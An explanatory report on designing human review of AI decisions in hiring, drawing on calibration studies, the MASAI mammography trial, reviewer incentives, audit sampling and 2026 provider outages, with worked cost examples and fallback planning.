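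The best system to pair with a person may not be the most accurate one. Suppose a recruiter can review 200 of 1,000 applications and gets 10% of those reviews wrong. Tool A gets 100 of the 1,000 applications wrong but doesn't indicate which, so the employer picks 200 at random for review. Tool B gets 150 wrong, but all of them are among the 200 it marks as uncertain, so the recruiter reviews those. If the recruiter's decision replaces the tool's, about 100 final decisions are wrong with Tool A and about 20 with Tool B.

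| | Wrong decisions by the tool alone | Wrong decisions with the recruiter |
|---|---|---|
| Tool A | 100 | 100 (80 unreviewed, 20 by the recruiter) |
| Tool B | 150 | 20 (all by the recruiter) |

*Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues, 2022) therefore recommends training software to cover the reviewer's weaknesses instead of minimising its own average error. This is harder in practice than in the example. Bansal and colleagues trained models to maximise the expected payoff of person and software together. The actual payoff rose from 0.593 to 0.654 on one artificial dataset but fell on all four real datasets, which covered credit, reoffending and hospital deaths.

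*The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019) reports better results with photographs used to diagnose an eye disease caused by diabetes. Doctors misjudged about 5.5% of the photographs and an algorithm about 4%. Dividing the photographs between them reduced the error to roughly 3.5%. The algorithm made no mistakes on about 40% of the photographs. Leaving the easy ones to it freed several doctors to look at each difficult one, so part of the gain came from second opinions. The study used gradings that doctors had already made, so it did not test how doctors would behave when given only difficult cases.

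Handing over the whole decision can also waste information. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) shows that choosing between person and machine can fall short of the best decision when each has only part of the evidence. For example, if the software has an applicant's test results and a recruiter has spoken to a former employer, the best decision uses both pieces of evidence.

### How reliable is a language model's confidence?

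Deferral by uncertainty requires an estimate of p for each case. A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so answers given with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. Language models are often miscalibrated. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reported about 98% confidence on most of its answers but got only about 82% of them right. If an employer trusted that confidence and reviewed only answers with more than a 10% risk of error, it would accept these answers without review, believing the risk was 2% when it was about 18%. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the same test, and mildly overconfident when the relevant evidence was buried.

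The gap between a model's confidence and its success rate can be much wider on difficult work. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) asked a model to estimate its chances of resolving 87 open problems in geometry. Its estimates averaged 62%, but it solved nine (10%). In *Last Step Matters* (2026), AI agents halfway through long tasks reported 77% confidence, but they completed only 31% of the tasks successfully.

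A badly calibrated model can still rank cases usefully. In about 71% of random pairs of one solved and one unsolved geometry problem, the model had given the solved problem a higher chance of success. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) likewise treats stated confidence as useful for ranking, but not as a probability until it is recalibrated. An employer with time for 200 reviews could therefore give recruiters the 200 rejections with the lowest stated confidence, without assuming the percentages are accurate.

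Sometimes even ranking cases by confidence doesn't help. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested how well six leading models could guess an author's age from written answers. For five of them, confidence was either unrelated to whether the guess was right or tended to be higher when it was wrong. Judging people from their writing is closer to recruitment than geometry is, so an employer should test the ranking on its own task. On *ConfidenceBench* (2026), larger models were consistently better calibrated than smaller ones of the same generation, but newer models were not always better than older ones. A company that buys a small, cheap model to screen thousands of applications may therefore get poor confidence estimates.

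Models also differ in how accurate a prediction must be before they act on it without asking a person. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) asked eight language models to predict human decisions, including loan approvals, and then either implement each prediction or escalate it to a person. They told the models how accurate a prediction was likely to be and measured the accuracy at which each model escalated half the time. This was 53% for GPT-5-mini, barely better than a coin toss, and 91% for the smaller GPT-5-nano. An employer that switched between these models could greatly increase or reduce the number of cases sent to its recruiters, even if its instructions stayed the same.

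When the researchers gave no accuracy figure, they could infer each model's estimate of its own accuracy. The models were overconfident in 66% of the combinations of model and condition tested. GPT-5-mini's average estimate was 80%, close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but only because large errors cancelled out. Its estimate was 38 percentage points too low in one loan condition and 27 points too high in one condition on abusive comments.

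DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then told the models that a wrong answer cost four times as much as escalating. When GPT-5-mini also used more reasoning, its share of correct choices between acting and escalating rose from 65% to 87%. Training another model to work out the expected cost step by step raised its share to almost 100%, but this fell to about 84% when the model wasn't given its accuracy figure, because it made one up. Somebody therefore still had to measure the model's accuracy. The experiment also counted answers as accurate if they matched past human decisions, so a hiring tool could score well by repeating recruiters' prejudices.

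The usual remedy is to test the system on cases with known answers. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) uses one set of cases to convert stated confidence into a measured probability, then chooses a threshold that keeps errors among automatic decisions below a limit. Employers can't easily do this for rejections, because they rarely learn which ones were wrong.

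### Mistakes that confidence does not reveal

A system may not report doubt about a case unlike anything in its training data. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) therefore distinguishes ambiguity from novelty. An applicant who scores 0.49 when the threshold is 0.5 is an ambiguous case. A nurse with a type of diploma that was absent from the training data is a novel case, and the software may reject her with high confidence. The employer needs a separate check that sends unfamiliar cases to a person whatever their score. Police could similarly refuse to search with a blurry photograph of a screen, even if the software would return a 93% match.

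Software can also be inconsistent about familiar cases. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, wrote several versions of the same résumé, changing the wording and layout but keeping the evidence of competence the same. They found that language models that were good at identifying stronger candidates could still change their decisions when the presentation changed. An employer could score each application in two formats and send it to a recruiter if the results differ.

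The reviewer may also make the same mistakes as the software. For example, an unfamiliar diploma may confuse both. Suppose the software is wrong about 30% of the cases it passes on, and a wrong decision costs $1,000. A reviewer who is wrong about 10% of those cases saves $200 per case before staff costs. But if 10% is the reviewer's average over all cases, and the error rate on the difficult cases passed on is 28%, the saving is only $20. The employer must therefore measure the reviewers' error rate on the cases they will actually receive.

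### What a random sample can find

A reviewer who sees only the cases the software was unsure about will never see the mistakes it made with confidence. A random sample of rejections can include those mistakes because it is drawn regardless of confidence. If 5% of rejections are wrong, a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of containing at least one wrong rejection (1 − 0.95⁶⁰), and reading it takes three hours instead of 50.

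A larger sample can show that errors are rare. If the true error rate were 1%, a sample of 300 would contain no errors only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). Finding none in 300 therefore shows with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. Checking that many cases takes 15 hours. Finding none in 60 only shows that the rate is below about 5%, which could still mean 50 wrongly rejected people for the average pymetrics position.

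These figures assume that the reviewer recognises every wrong rejection. A reviewer who recognises only half of them has a 78% chance of finding at least one in the sample of 60. If that reviewer finds none in a sample of 300, the result puts the rate below 2% instead of 1%. A sample with no wrong rejections can also miss a problem that affects a small group. If 4% of the rejected applicants have foreign diplomas, a sample of 300 will include about 12 of them, and 12 correct rejections can't rule out an error rate of 20% in that group. The employer should sample such groups separately.

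An audit mainly measures the problem and does little for wrongly rejected people outside the sample. If 50 of 1,005 rejections are wrong, a sample of 60 will contain about three of them, and the other 47 or so people stay rejected unless the employer acts on the findings. But the audit provides the estimate of p used in the review rule, and it can show whether the software's low-confidence rejections are wrong more often than its others.

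### The MASAI breast-screening trial

The best randomised test of routing cases by AI score comes from medicine. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram (breast X-ray). The MASAI trial assigned 105,934 women to this double reading or to a process in which AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each examination that scored 1 to 9, and two read each that scored 10. Examinations that the AI could not process got the standard double reading.

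Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, report interim results for the first 80,000 women. The AI-supported process needed 44.3% fewer readings, and cancers were concentrated among the high scores:

| AI risk score | Women | Cancers found at screening | Cancers per 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | 0.2 |
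| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 72.3 |

The table can't show how many cancers the radiologists missed among the low scores. To find those, the researchers followed the women for two years and counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published the final results:

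| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial met its aim of showing that routing would not increase interval cancers by more than 20%. The ratio between the groups was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). There were 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance, although a news release published by ecancer, *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), presents it as a 12% reduction. The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but some of the additional cancers found might never have caused harm. In the interim results, screening with AI found 60 cancers that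 had not spread into surrounding tissue, compared with 38 without it, and doctors can't always tell which of these need treatment.

Radiologists in the trial also saw the risk score, and for scores of 8 and above the AI marked suspicious areas, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from sending the right cases to two readers. Lång and colleagues wanted the score to make radiologists more alert to high-risk cases. They found no increase in false positives, but they warn that radiologists could come to rely on the score too much over time. The trial used one AI system and one type of X-ray machine, and most of the radiologists were experienced. England has now begun a trial with nearly 700,000 women, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

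An employer can't cite MASAI as evidence for rejecting people automatically, because a radiologist read every mammogram, including those with the lowest risk scores. A closer parallel is a Norwegian proposal to send only high-risk scans to a radiologist. Yao and Chae (2026) report in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* that this could cut radiologists' reading by about 70% and miss 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. These estimates come from past scans, so they don't show what would happen to women whose scans no radiologist read.

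Cancer screening also has advantages that hiring lacks. Screening found no cancer in about 994 of every 1,000 women, and the AI could sort most of them into a group with very few cancers. There is no comparable evidence that a hiring tool can identify a large group of applicants with almost no good candidates. A missed cancer often comes to light within two years, unlike a wrong rejection.

False alarms have different consequences in policing than in breast screening. A woman with a suspicious mammogram gets further tests before anyone treats her, but police may jail a suspect before checking further, as they did Jalil Richardson. A second radiologist can also find a tumour that the first overlooked, because the evidence is in the image, whereas a second look at a face match adds little.

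Employers could still copy the trial's method by randomly assigning applications to the existing process or to one that routes them by score. They could then interview a random sample of the people each process rejected, with interviewers who don't know which process rejected each person. The good candidates in those samples would be the equivalent of interval cancers, and counting them would show which process misses more.

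## How to organise review that can change the outcome

Sending the right cases to a reviewer achieves little if the reviewer can't change the result. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues that a reviewer must meet four conditions to reduce the risks of an AI system. The last column of the table applies them to an employer that screens applications with software.

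| Condition | What it means | What the employer has to provide |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The reviewer can change the outcome | Authority to overrule the tool before the rejection goes out, and free interview places |
| Epistemic access | The reviewer knows enough to recognise an error and correct it | The original application, the tool's known weaknesses and time to make enquiries |
| Self-control | The reviewer can pay attention and act on their own judgement | A manageable number of files and work that isn't too monotonous |
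| Fitting intentions | The reviewer wants to prevent the harm | Targets and appraisals that don't reward quick agreement |

Without open interview places, a reviewer may have only what Sterz and colleagues call "pseudo-options". If a recruiter marks a rejected nurse as suitable after the manager has filled every place, the nurse stays rejected.

The first three conditions are also their test of moral responsibility. On this account, a recruiter who had no time to open the files isn't responsible for wrongly rejecting candidates, even if the recruiter's name is on every rejection.

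Sterz and colleagues deliberately do not specify how much knowledge or power is enough, because this varies between jobs. An employer can therefore use the conditions to find out what a reviewer lacks, but not to predict how many errors the reviewer will catch.

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) turn the conditions into a template and fill it in for an employer whose software scores recorded video interviews from 0 to 100. Poor sound causes transcription errors, especially for applicants whose first language isn't English, and these can lower their scores. The hiring manager gets a warning when a transcription looks unreliable and can ignore the score. A technician compares scores between groups of applicants, a compliance officer judges whether a reported problem is unfair, and either of them can stop the tool.

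Filling in the template also exposed a risk that two people with formal oversight duties would each leave the problem to the other. Sterz and colleagues describe another weakness in the example as a role conflict. The hiring manager has to fill the job quickly but must also protect applicants from unfair scores, which may mean interviewing more people who look weaker on paper. An employer can reduce this conflict by giving the review to a recruiter who isn't responsible for filling that vacancy.

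### Judging before seeing the score

Hiding a score until reviewers have recorded their own decision stops it from anchoring them. A weaker remedy is to show the score but make reviewers think before they answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos studied such "cognitive forcing functions" in 2021, and *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) cites their work among attempts to reduce over-reliance on AI. According to Sterz and colleagues, making people spend some time on a case before deciding seems to partly reduce anchoring, but it also makes them less willing to accept the system.

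A later experiment suggests that seeing the AI's answer affects how well people review it. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence. Showing people the model's two most likely answers made them much more accurate where the model was right, but hardly helped where it was wrong. This difference did not appear when people answered smaller parts of a question without seeing the model's answers. An employer could similarly ask a recruiter how long an applicant has worked on a hospital ward and whether her diploma is valid, instead of asking whether the tool's rejection was correct.

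Offering several answers can still help in some tasks. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which people became more accurate when they had to choose from a short list that very probably contained the right answer. But such a list can't help much when the only options are "interview" and "reject".

Removing the score from the screen is also not enough to hide it. A recruiter who receives only rejected applications knows the tool's result, so the batch has to include some applications that the tool recommended. If a second recruiter reads the file, the first recruiter's decision has to be hidden too.

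*Better Together* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) used a blind final interview to test whether an AI's information improved recruiters' choices. All the candidates had completed an AI interview for a technical job. Some recruiters saw only a candidate's résumé and a score for how well it matched the job, while others also saw a report on the AI interview. A hiring manager then interviewed the shortlisted candidates without seeing the reports or knowing which recruiters had chosen them. Of the candidates chosen with the report, 46% passed, compared with 29% of those chosen without it. The estimated difference was 17.5 percentage points with a standard error of 8.5, so its true size is quite uncertain. Two of the paper's four authors are affiliated with the company that built the AI interviewer. But the manager's verdict was at least an independent check, because the AI report could not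 influence it directly.

Police could use a similar method before an arrest by removing the face match, and everything that depends on it, from the case file they give a supervisor. In an emergency control room, judging a call before seeing the software's priority may delay an ambulance. A supervisor can instead listen to a sample of recordings afterwards without seeing that priority, although this comes too late to help those callers.

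### What explanations can and can't do

*Show me the evidence* (2026) divides remedies for over-reliance into those that encourage people to weigh the evidence themselves and those that explain the system or show how certain it is. Gaube and colleagues say explanations don't guarantee that a reviewer will understand the system or intervene reliably. They cite a personnel selection experiment by Cecil and colleagues (2024), in which explanations did not reduce the harm done by incorrect AI advice.

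The explanation for a mistake usually comes from the system that made it. Suppose a tool doesn't recognise a nurse's foreign diploma and rejects the application with the explanation "required qualification missing". This accurately describes the tool's reasoning, but it makes a wrong decision look well founded. A link to the scanned diploma, which the recruiter could check, would be more useful, as would a warning that the tool had trouble reading the document, like the warning about poor transcription in Gaube and colleagues' example.

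### Workload and the freedom to disagree

Productivity targets can reward reviewers for accepting AI outputs quickly. Suppose a recruiter must review 60 applications an hour and spend ten minutes reporting each override. Overriding three rejections leaves 30 minutes for the other 57 applications, or about 32 seconds each, so the easiest way to meet the target is to agree with the tool.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends requiring a written reason for agreement as well as disagreement, which would reduce the incentive to agree with the system. It also recommends giving reviewers a manageable workload and ensuring that overriding the system does not harm their careers. These recommendations are sensible, but they aren't experimental results, so it is unclear how many more errors reviewers would catch.

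Employers should judge reviewers by how well they tell right outputs from wrong ones, not by how often they disagree with the tool. They should not set a quota for overrides. If a tool is wrong 1% of the time and the employer demands a 5% override rate, reviewers must overrule at least four correct outputs for every wrong one. Employers should also protect reviewers who disagree without assuming that they are right. Aka and colleagues cite research in which managers who overrode a job test hired people who left sooner than those the test would have selected.

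Boredom is a problem even without a quota. In the workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 student answers, less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer, which they found frustrating and ineffective. They preferred to look for the AI's typical mistakes or concentrate on borderline cases. The workshops were small and studied people's experience, so they don't show which approach finds the most errors.

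### How to tell whether review works

The override rate is easy to calculate but says little on its own. These invented cases all have the same rate for 1,000 outputs:

| Situation | Wrong outputs | Wrong outputs overruled | Correct outputs overruled | Override rate | Wrong final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good tool, attentive reviewer | 20 | 18 | 2 | 2% | 4 |
| Poor tool, inattentive reviewer | 200 | 16 | 4 | 2% | 188 |
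| Good tool, reviewer with poor judgement | 20 | 0 | 20 | 2% | 40 |

An employer can tell these situations apart only by counting separately how often a reviewer agrees with correct outputs and with incorrect ones. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls accepting incorrect advice over-reliance and rejecting correct advice under-reliance. The attentive reviewer accepts 10% of the incorrect outputs, and the inattentive one accepts 92%. Both reject well under 1% of the correct outputs.

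Employers usually don't know which real outputs are wrong, but they can test reviewers by planting cases where the right answer is known. For example, they could take the old application of someone who now does the job well, change the identifying details, attach a low score and put it among the real files. They should also plant unsuitable applications with correct low scores, because otherwise a reviewer who overturned every low score would get full marks. Someone must remove the test cases before they take up interview places.

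A few test cases give only a rough estimate of how often a reviewer catches errors. If a reviewer catches 16 of 20 planted errors, the true rate could plausibly be from 56% to 94%. If they catch 80 of 100, the range is about 71% to 87%. An employer may therefore need to combine results over several months. It should also make the planted errors about as subtle and as rare as real ones, since reviewers may be more alert when errors are common.

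An employer can measure a score's influence by having reviewers record one decision before seeing it and another afterwards. If a reviewer judges 70 of 100 wrongly scored applications correctly before seeing the scores, but only 50 afterwards, seeing the scores has led to 20 fewer correct decisions. The employer should make the same comparison for correctly scored applications, where seeing the score may help.

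A very short review time can show that nobody reviewed the case properly. A recruiter who confirms a rejection after four seconds can't have read the application. But a long review isn't necessarily careful, because the recruiter may have left the file open while doing something else. If the employer sets a minimum time, recruiters can meet it by waiting.

### When AI interviews and recruiters decide

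An employer can also have AI conduct the interviews and leave the hiring decisions to recruiters, as in Jabarian and Henkel's field experiment on entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. The AI followed the same interview guide as the recruiters and could ask follow-up questions. Recruiters then made their decisions using the recording, the transcript and a separate test of language and reasoning.

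The main comparison covers 40,103 applications assigned to the AI and 13,557 assigned to a human interviewer. The interview scores below come from people who applied in person, and the times come from successful remote applicants.

| | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Applications that led to an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Recruiters' average score for the interview (1 to 3) | 1.90 | 2.01 |
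| Median time from interview to offer decision | 2.6 days | 6.7 days |
| Survey respondents who reported gender discrimination | 5.98% | 3.30% |

The additional offers don't seem to have gone to worse workers. Among people who accepted an offer, those interviewed by the AI were 6% more likely to be in the job a month later. The 2026 version of Jabarian and Henkel's paper also reports no decline in new hires' productivity. But *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* points out that the productivity records don't cover everyone hired, and the results come from one provider, one labour market and one type of job.

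Recruiters treated the AI's interviews with some caution. An interview score one standard deviation higher raised the chance of an offer by about 10 percentage points when recruiters had done the interview themselves, and by about 7 points when the AI had done it. After AI interviews, recruiters also seemed to give more weight to the language test, which was a useful check because its result didn't depend on the AI's questions.

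The experiment doesn't show whether recruiters would catch an AI's wrong decision, because the AI interviewed applicants but made no decisions about them. It also doesn't show how many good applicants the recruiters rejected. Recruiters judged their own interviews in one group and the AI's interviews in the other. No group had one recruiter ask the questions and another decide, so some of the effect may come from separating the two jobs rather than from the AI.

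With AI interviews, applicants were interviewed sooner, but recruiters took longer to review the interviews, and the median time from application to starting work was 22 days instead of 19. If an employer doesn't set aside time for these reviews, recruiters may skim the transcripts. Jabarian and Henkel estimate that in the Philippines a human interview costs about $2.48 and an AI interview $1.30 to $3.03, so the saving there is small or non-existent. Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the recruitment firm after the study.

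Some applicants also need an alternative to an AI interview. In the experiment, 5% ended the interview because they didn't want to speak to an AI, and 7% of interviews had technical problems. In Aka and colleagues' study, about 75% of the people invited to a 30- to 40-minute AI interview didn't complete it. A compulsory AI interview can therefore exclude people before a recruiter considers them.

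### A recruitment process from application to rejection

Suppose a hospital receives 400 applications for five jobs. Staff time costs $40 an hour, and the software costs 50 cents per application. Recruiter A reads every application without seeing its score, and recruiter B reads the disputed ones. Neither is responsible for filling the jobs. These are the steps, with invented numbers:

| Step | Who sees what | Who may overrule the result | What the hospital records | Cost |
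|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | The software reads 400 applications, and only a coordinator sees the scores | Recruiter B | Score and software version | $200 |
| First reading | Recruiter A reads the 400 applications and 10 test cases for three minutes each, without scores | Recruiter B | Decision, reason and time taken | $820 |
| Comparison | The coordinator prepares the test cases and compares A's decisions with the scores | Nobody, because this step decides nothing | Disagreements and test results | $120 |
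| Second reading | Recruiter B reads 80 applications for six minutes each, without scores or A's decisions | The head of recruitment, with written reasons | Decision and reason | $320 |
| Interview | The hiring manager interviews 46 people for half an hour each and sees only their applications | The head of recruitment, with written reasons | Answers and marks for fixed questions | $920 |
| Rejection | The coordinator spends a minute on each of 395 letters, using the recorded reasons | Recruiter B, before the letter goes out | Who decided, when and why | $263 |

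Recruiter A's decisions match the software's recommendations to invite 30 applicants and reject 320. They differ on the other 50, so recruiter B reads those applications, mixed with 30 chosen at random from the agreed rejections. B invites 15 of the 50, nine of whom the software had recommended against and six of whom A had rejected. B also invites one of the 30 applicants from the agreed rejections.

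This last result suggests there may be about ten more good candidates among the agreed rejections. But one in 30 is compatible with a true rate from almost zero to 17%, so the hospital should read more of the rejected applications before sending the letters. Reading another 60 at six minutes each would cost $240. A second AI model would be cheaper than recruiter B, but it might repeat the first one's mistakes.

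The whole process costs $2,643 without that additional reading. Sending the software's top 46 candidates straight to interview would cost $1,383, so the readings and comparison add $1,260, or $3.15 per applicant. The software is useful because it finds people whom recruiter A overlooked, though it doesn't save A any reading. The hospital should keep paying for it only if the people it finds do well in the blind interviews.

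Reading every application wouldn't be practical for the average pymetrics position. The employer could instead give recruiter A the 200 lowest-confidence rejections, mixed with 100 applications that the tool recommended. Reading all 300 would take 15 hours and cost $600, but in practice the tool alone would still decide the other 805 or so rejections.

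## How to keep deciding when the AI system is unavailable

If the hospital's scoring software fails for a morning, recruiter A can keep reading applications and the coordinator can compare the scores later. If an ambulance service lets software answer half of its calls and that software fails, somebody else must answer them within seconds, so the hospital's fallback of postponing some of the work would not help.

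### Outages, overload and withdrawn models

Most organisations use AI that runs on a provider's computers. Their software sends each application or call there over the internet, and a fault anywhere along the way can stop the service. On 23 July 2026, users of ChatGPT and of OpenAI's API (the connection through which other companies' software uses its models) got errors for almost seven hours. OpenAI (2026) traced the problem to an infrastructure provider whose maintenance system had wrongly extended routine work to some network devices. Service began to recover after three and a half hours, but then the provider's automatic defence against malicious floods of traffic blocked legitimate traffic, causing a second wave of errors.

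Providers can also run short of computing capacity. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* describes how Anthropic limited customers' use of Claude at busy times before it leased an entire data centre from SpaceX. An employer that reaches such a limit partway through scoring 2,000 applications will have scores for only some of them.

Complaints about AI services rose sharply in early 2026. IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* uses data from Downdetector, a website where users report faults, to count the days on which a service drew more than ten times its usual (median) number of reports. Four large AI services had six such days between them in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026, including 39 for Claude. These figures measure complaints rather than hours of downtime. Claude was also gaining users quickly, which may explain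 part of the rise, because the same fault draws more complaints when more people use the service.

The providers' own figures are more useful for planning. Anthropic reported that its API was available about 99.05% of the time over the 90 days to late April 2026, a loss of roughly 20 hours, according to Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026). By early September, Anthropic's 90-day figure was 99.5% and the figure for OpenAI's APIs was 99.94%, according to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime*. These are averages across models and customers, so an individual customer may have much more downtime. A monitoring service cited in International Business Times' *Is ChatGPT Down?* counted 45 incidents at OpenAI in 90 days, with a median length of just under two hours.

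A provider may also have to withdraw a model that works. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order arrived at 5.21 pm and cited national security, but gave no details of the concern. *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the company disabled both models for everyone because it couldn't check nationality in real time. Its other models remained available.

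Fable 5 returned on 1 July. McCann (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, reports that it was unavailable for 19 days, and the dates support this figure over the shorter one given by Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. McCann also notes that the models came back with new safeguards and changes to access, so an employer that had used Fable 5 to score applications would have needed to test it again before relying on its old score threshold.

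Switching to a second American company might not have fully solved the problem. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the US government also asked OpenAI to limit its newest model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners. One government can therefore restrict several providers at once, even if they share no equipment.

### The outages of 3 September 2026

On the morning of 3 September, Claude, Grok (the chatbot of Musk's SpaceXAI) and ChatGPT all had problems at the same time. These are the times in California:

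| Service | Problems began | Provider declared them over | Provider's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 6.26 am | 9.16 am | An infrastructure issue |
| Grok | About 6.30 am | About 10.07 am | An outage at its computing centre in Memphis |
| ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex | 7.43 am | 9.55 am | A routing error |

The explanations come from Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) and the companies' public statements. Accounts of the times differ only slightly, except that ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* gives an end time for OpenAI's problems that is 40 minutes earlier.

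Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, calculates that all three services had problems at once for 93 minutes, from the start of OpenAI's fault to the end of Anthropic's. Some people may still have been able to use at least one of them during that time. OpenAI put in a fix at 8.17 am, though it later recorded a second period of errors. Anthropic's updates, copied in Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026), show that only two of its models still had problems at 8.25 am. Anthropic didn't list Claude Sonnet 5 as affected, so some customers may have been able to continue by switching to another Anthropic model.

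It is unclear whether the three services failed for the same reason. SpaceXAI apologised to its "impacted compute partners", which shows that the Memphis outage affected other companies. Anthropic has leased all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with more than 220,000 AI chips, from SpaceXAI, and Claude and Grok failed within minutes of each other. But SpaceXAI did not name Anthropic or Colossus 1 in its apology, and Anthropic has not said whether the two companies' problems were connected, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026). Claude recovered about 50 minutes before Grok, but this doesn't rule out a shared cause, because Anthropic also rents computers elsewhere and could have moved its work there.

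A connection between Memphis and Claude is therefore plausible but unconfirmed. There is much less reason to connect Memphis with ChatGPT, whose problems began more than an hour later. Some people on X suggested that Claude and Grok users had overwhelmed ChatGPT by switching to it, but this is conjecture. Others blamed a Microsoft data centre region, but Notebookcheck found no entry for that region in Microsoft's record of past incidents, and ITPro found that Amazon, Microsoft and Google had reported no cloud downtime that day.

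Customers still don't know which providers they can safely pair. Someone who used Grok as a backup for Claude would have lost both that morning. Google's Gemini had no officially confirmed outage, though some users complained.

### What a second provider adds

An AI service that works 99% of the time, close to the figure for Claude's API in the spring, is unavailable for 87.6 hours a year. If a second provider is equally reliable and the two fail independently, both will be down at the same time for 1% × 1% = 0.01% of the year, or about 53 minutes.

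If both providers use the same data centre, and it fails 0.2% of the time in addition to their own faults, both will be down for about 17.5 more hours a year.

| Arrangement | Time each year with no AI service |
|---|---|
| One provider | 87.6 hours |
| Two independent providers | 53 minutes |
| Two providers that share a data centre | 18.4 hours |
| Three providers that share a data centre | 17.5 hours |
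| Two that share a data centre and a third elsewhere | 11 minutes |

Adding a third provider in the same data centre reduces downtime by less than an hour, but adding one elsewhere removes almost all of it. In the joint-miss formula for two checks, sharing this data centre gives the two providers' failures a correlation of only about 0.17. A single shared failure can therefore cause most of the downtime they have in common, even when the providers usually fail at different times.

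Equipment in many places doesn't help if the same fault reaches all of it. In November 2025 Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, sent an oversized file throughout its network, and the file crashed the software handling the traffic. Info-Tech Research Group's *Overlapping AI outages expose an enterprise resilience gap* says the main disruption lasted just over three hours and full recovery took almost six.

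The table also leaves out the time it takes to switch providers. If the first provider fails 40 times a year and staff need ten minutes to switch each time, the organisation loses 6.7 hours a year, far more than the 53 minutes when both providers are down. Automatic switching can reduce this delay, but someone has to set it up and test it beforehand.

A service with high average uptime can still be suspended for a long time. The 19 days without Fable 5 amounted to 456 hours of downtime, about as much as a service with 99% uptime has in five years. An organisation should therefore plan separately for losing its AI for an hour and for losing it for a month.

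### Which fallback to use first

An organisation can switch to a second provider, apply simpler rules, do the work by hand or postpone it. That order is sensible when speed matters, because a second provider can usually handle the normal workload, which people working by hand often can't.

Ticong suggests testing the first option by removing the main model from a task and checking that employees can finish it with the backup, without asking for new access or rebuilding their instructions. For high-stakes decisions, the organisation also needs to check the backup's decisions and how often it passes cases to a person. The backup could be a smaller model that runs on the organisation's own computers. Notebookcheck recommends this because it works without an internet connection, though such models are less capable than the large rented ones.

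Simpler rules used while the AI system is unavailable should err towards the less harmful mistake. An ambulance service could tell operators to send an ambulance whenever a caller reports chest pain, trouble breathing or loss of consciousness. This will send some ambulances unnecessarily, but it is safer than leaving callers in a queue. An employer hiring nurses could check that each applicant holds a licence, and put on hold anyone whose licence it can't confirm. It shouldn't go back to rejecting people with a crude keyword filter while its usual software is down.

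Making decisions manually requires enough people who still know how to do it. Postponing a decision takes almost no preparation, but it is safe only if the person affected can wait.

For most job applications, recruiters should first choose to wait until the system is back. If applications close on Friday and interviews start two weeks later, a three-hour outage on Monday harms nobody. Switching to an untested model could do more harm than the delay. If the outage lasts for days, recruiters can read the hospital's 400 applications themselves in 20 hours, at three minutes each.

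The employer must still treat everyone alike while it waits. Suppose the software fails after scoring 250 of the 400 applications. If the manager starts filling interview places from those 250, the other 150 applicants may lose their chance because of the order in which the software processed the files. The employer should delay all decisions until every application has had the same treatment. It must also make sure that missing scores stay blank, because a tool that turned them into zeros would put those applicants at the bottom of the list.

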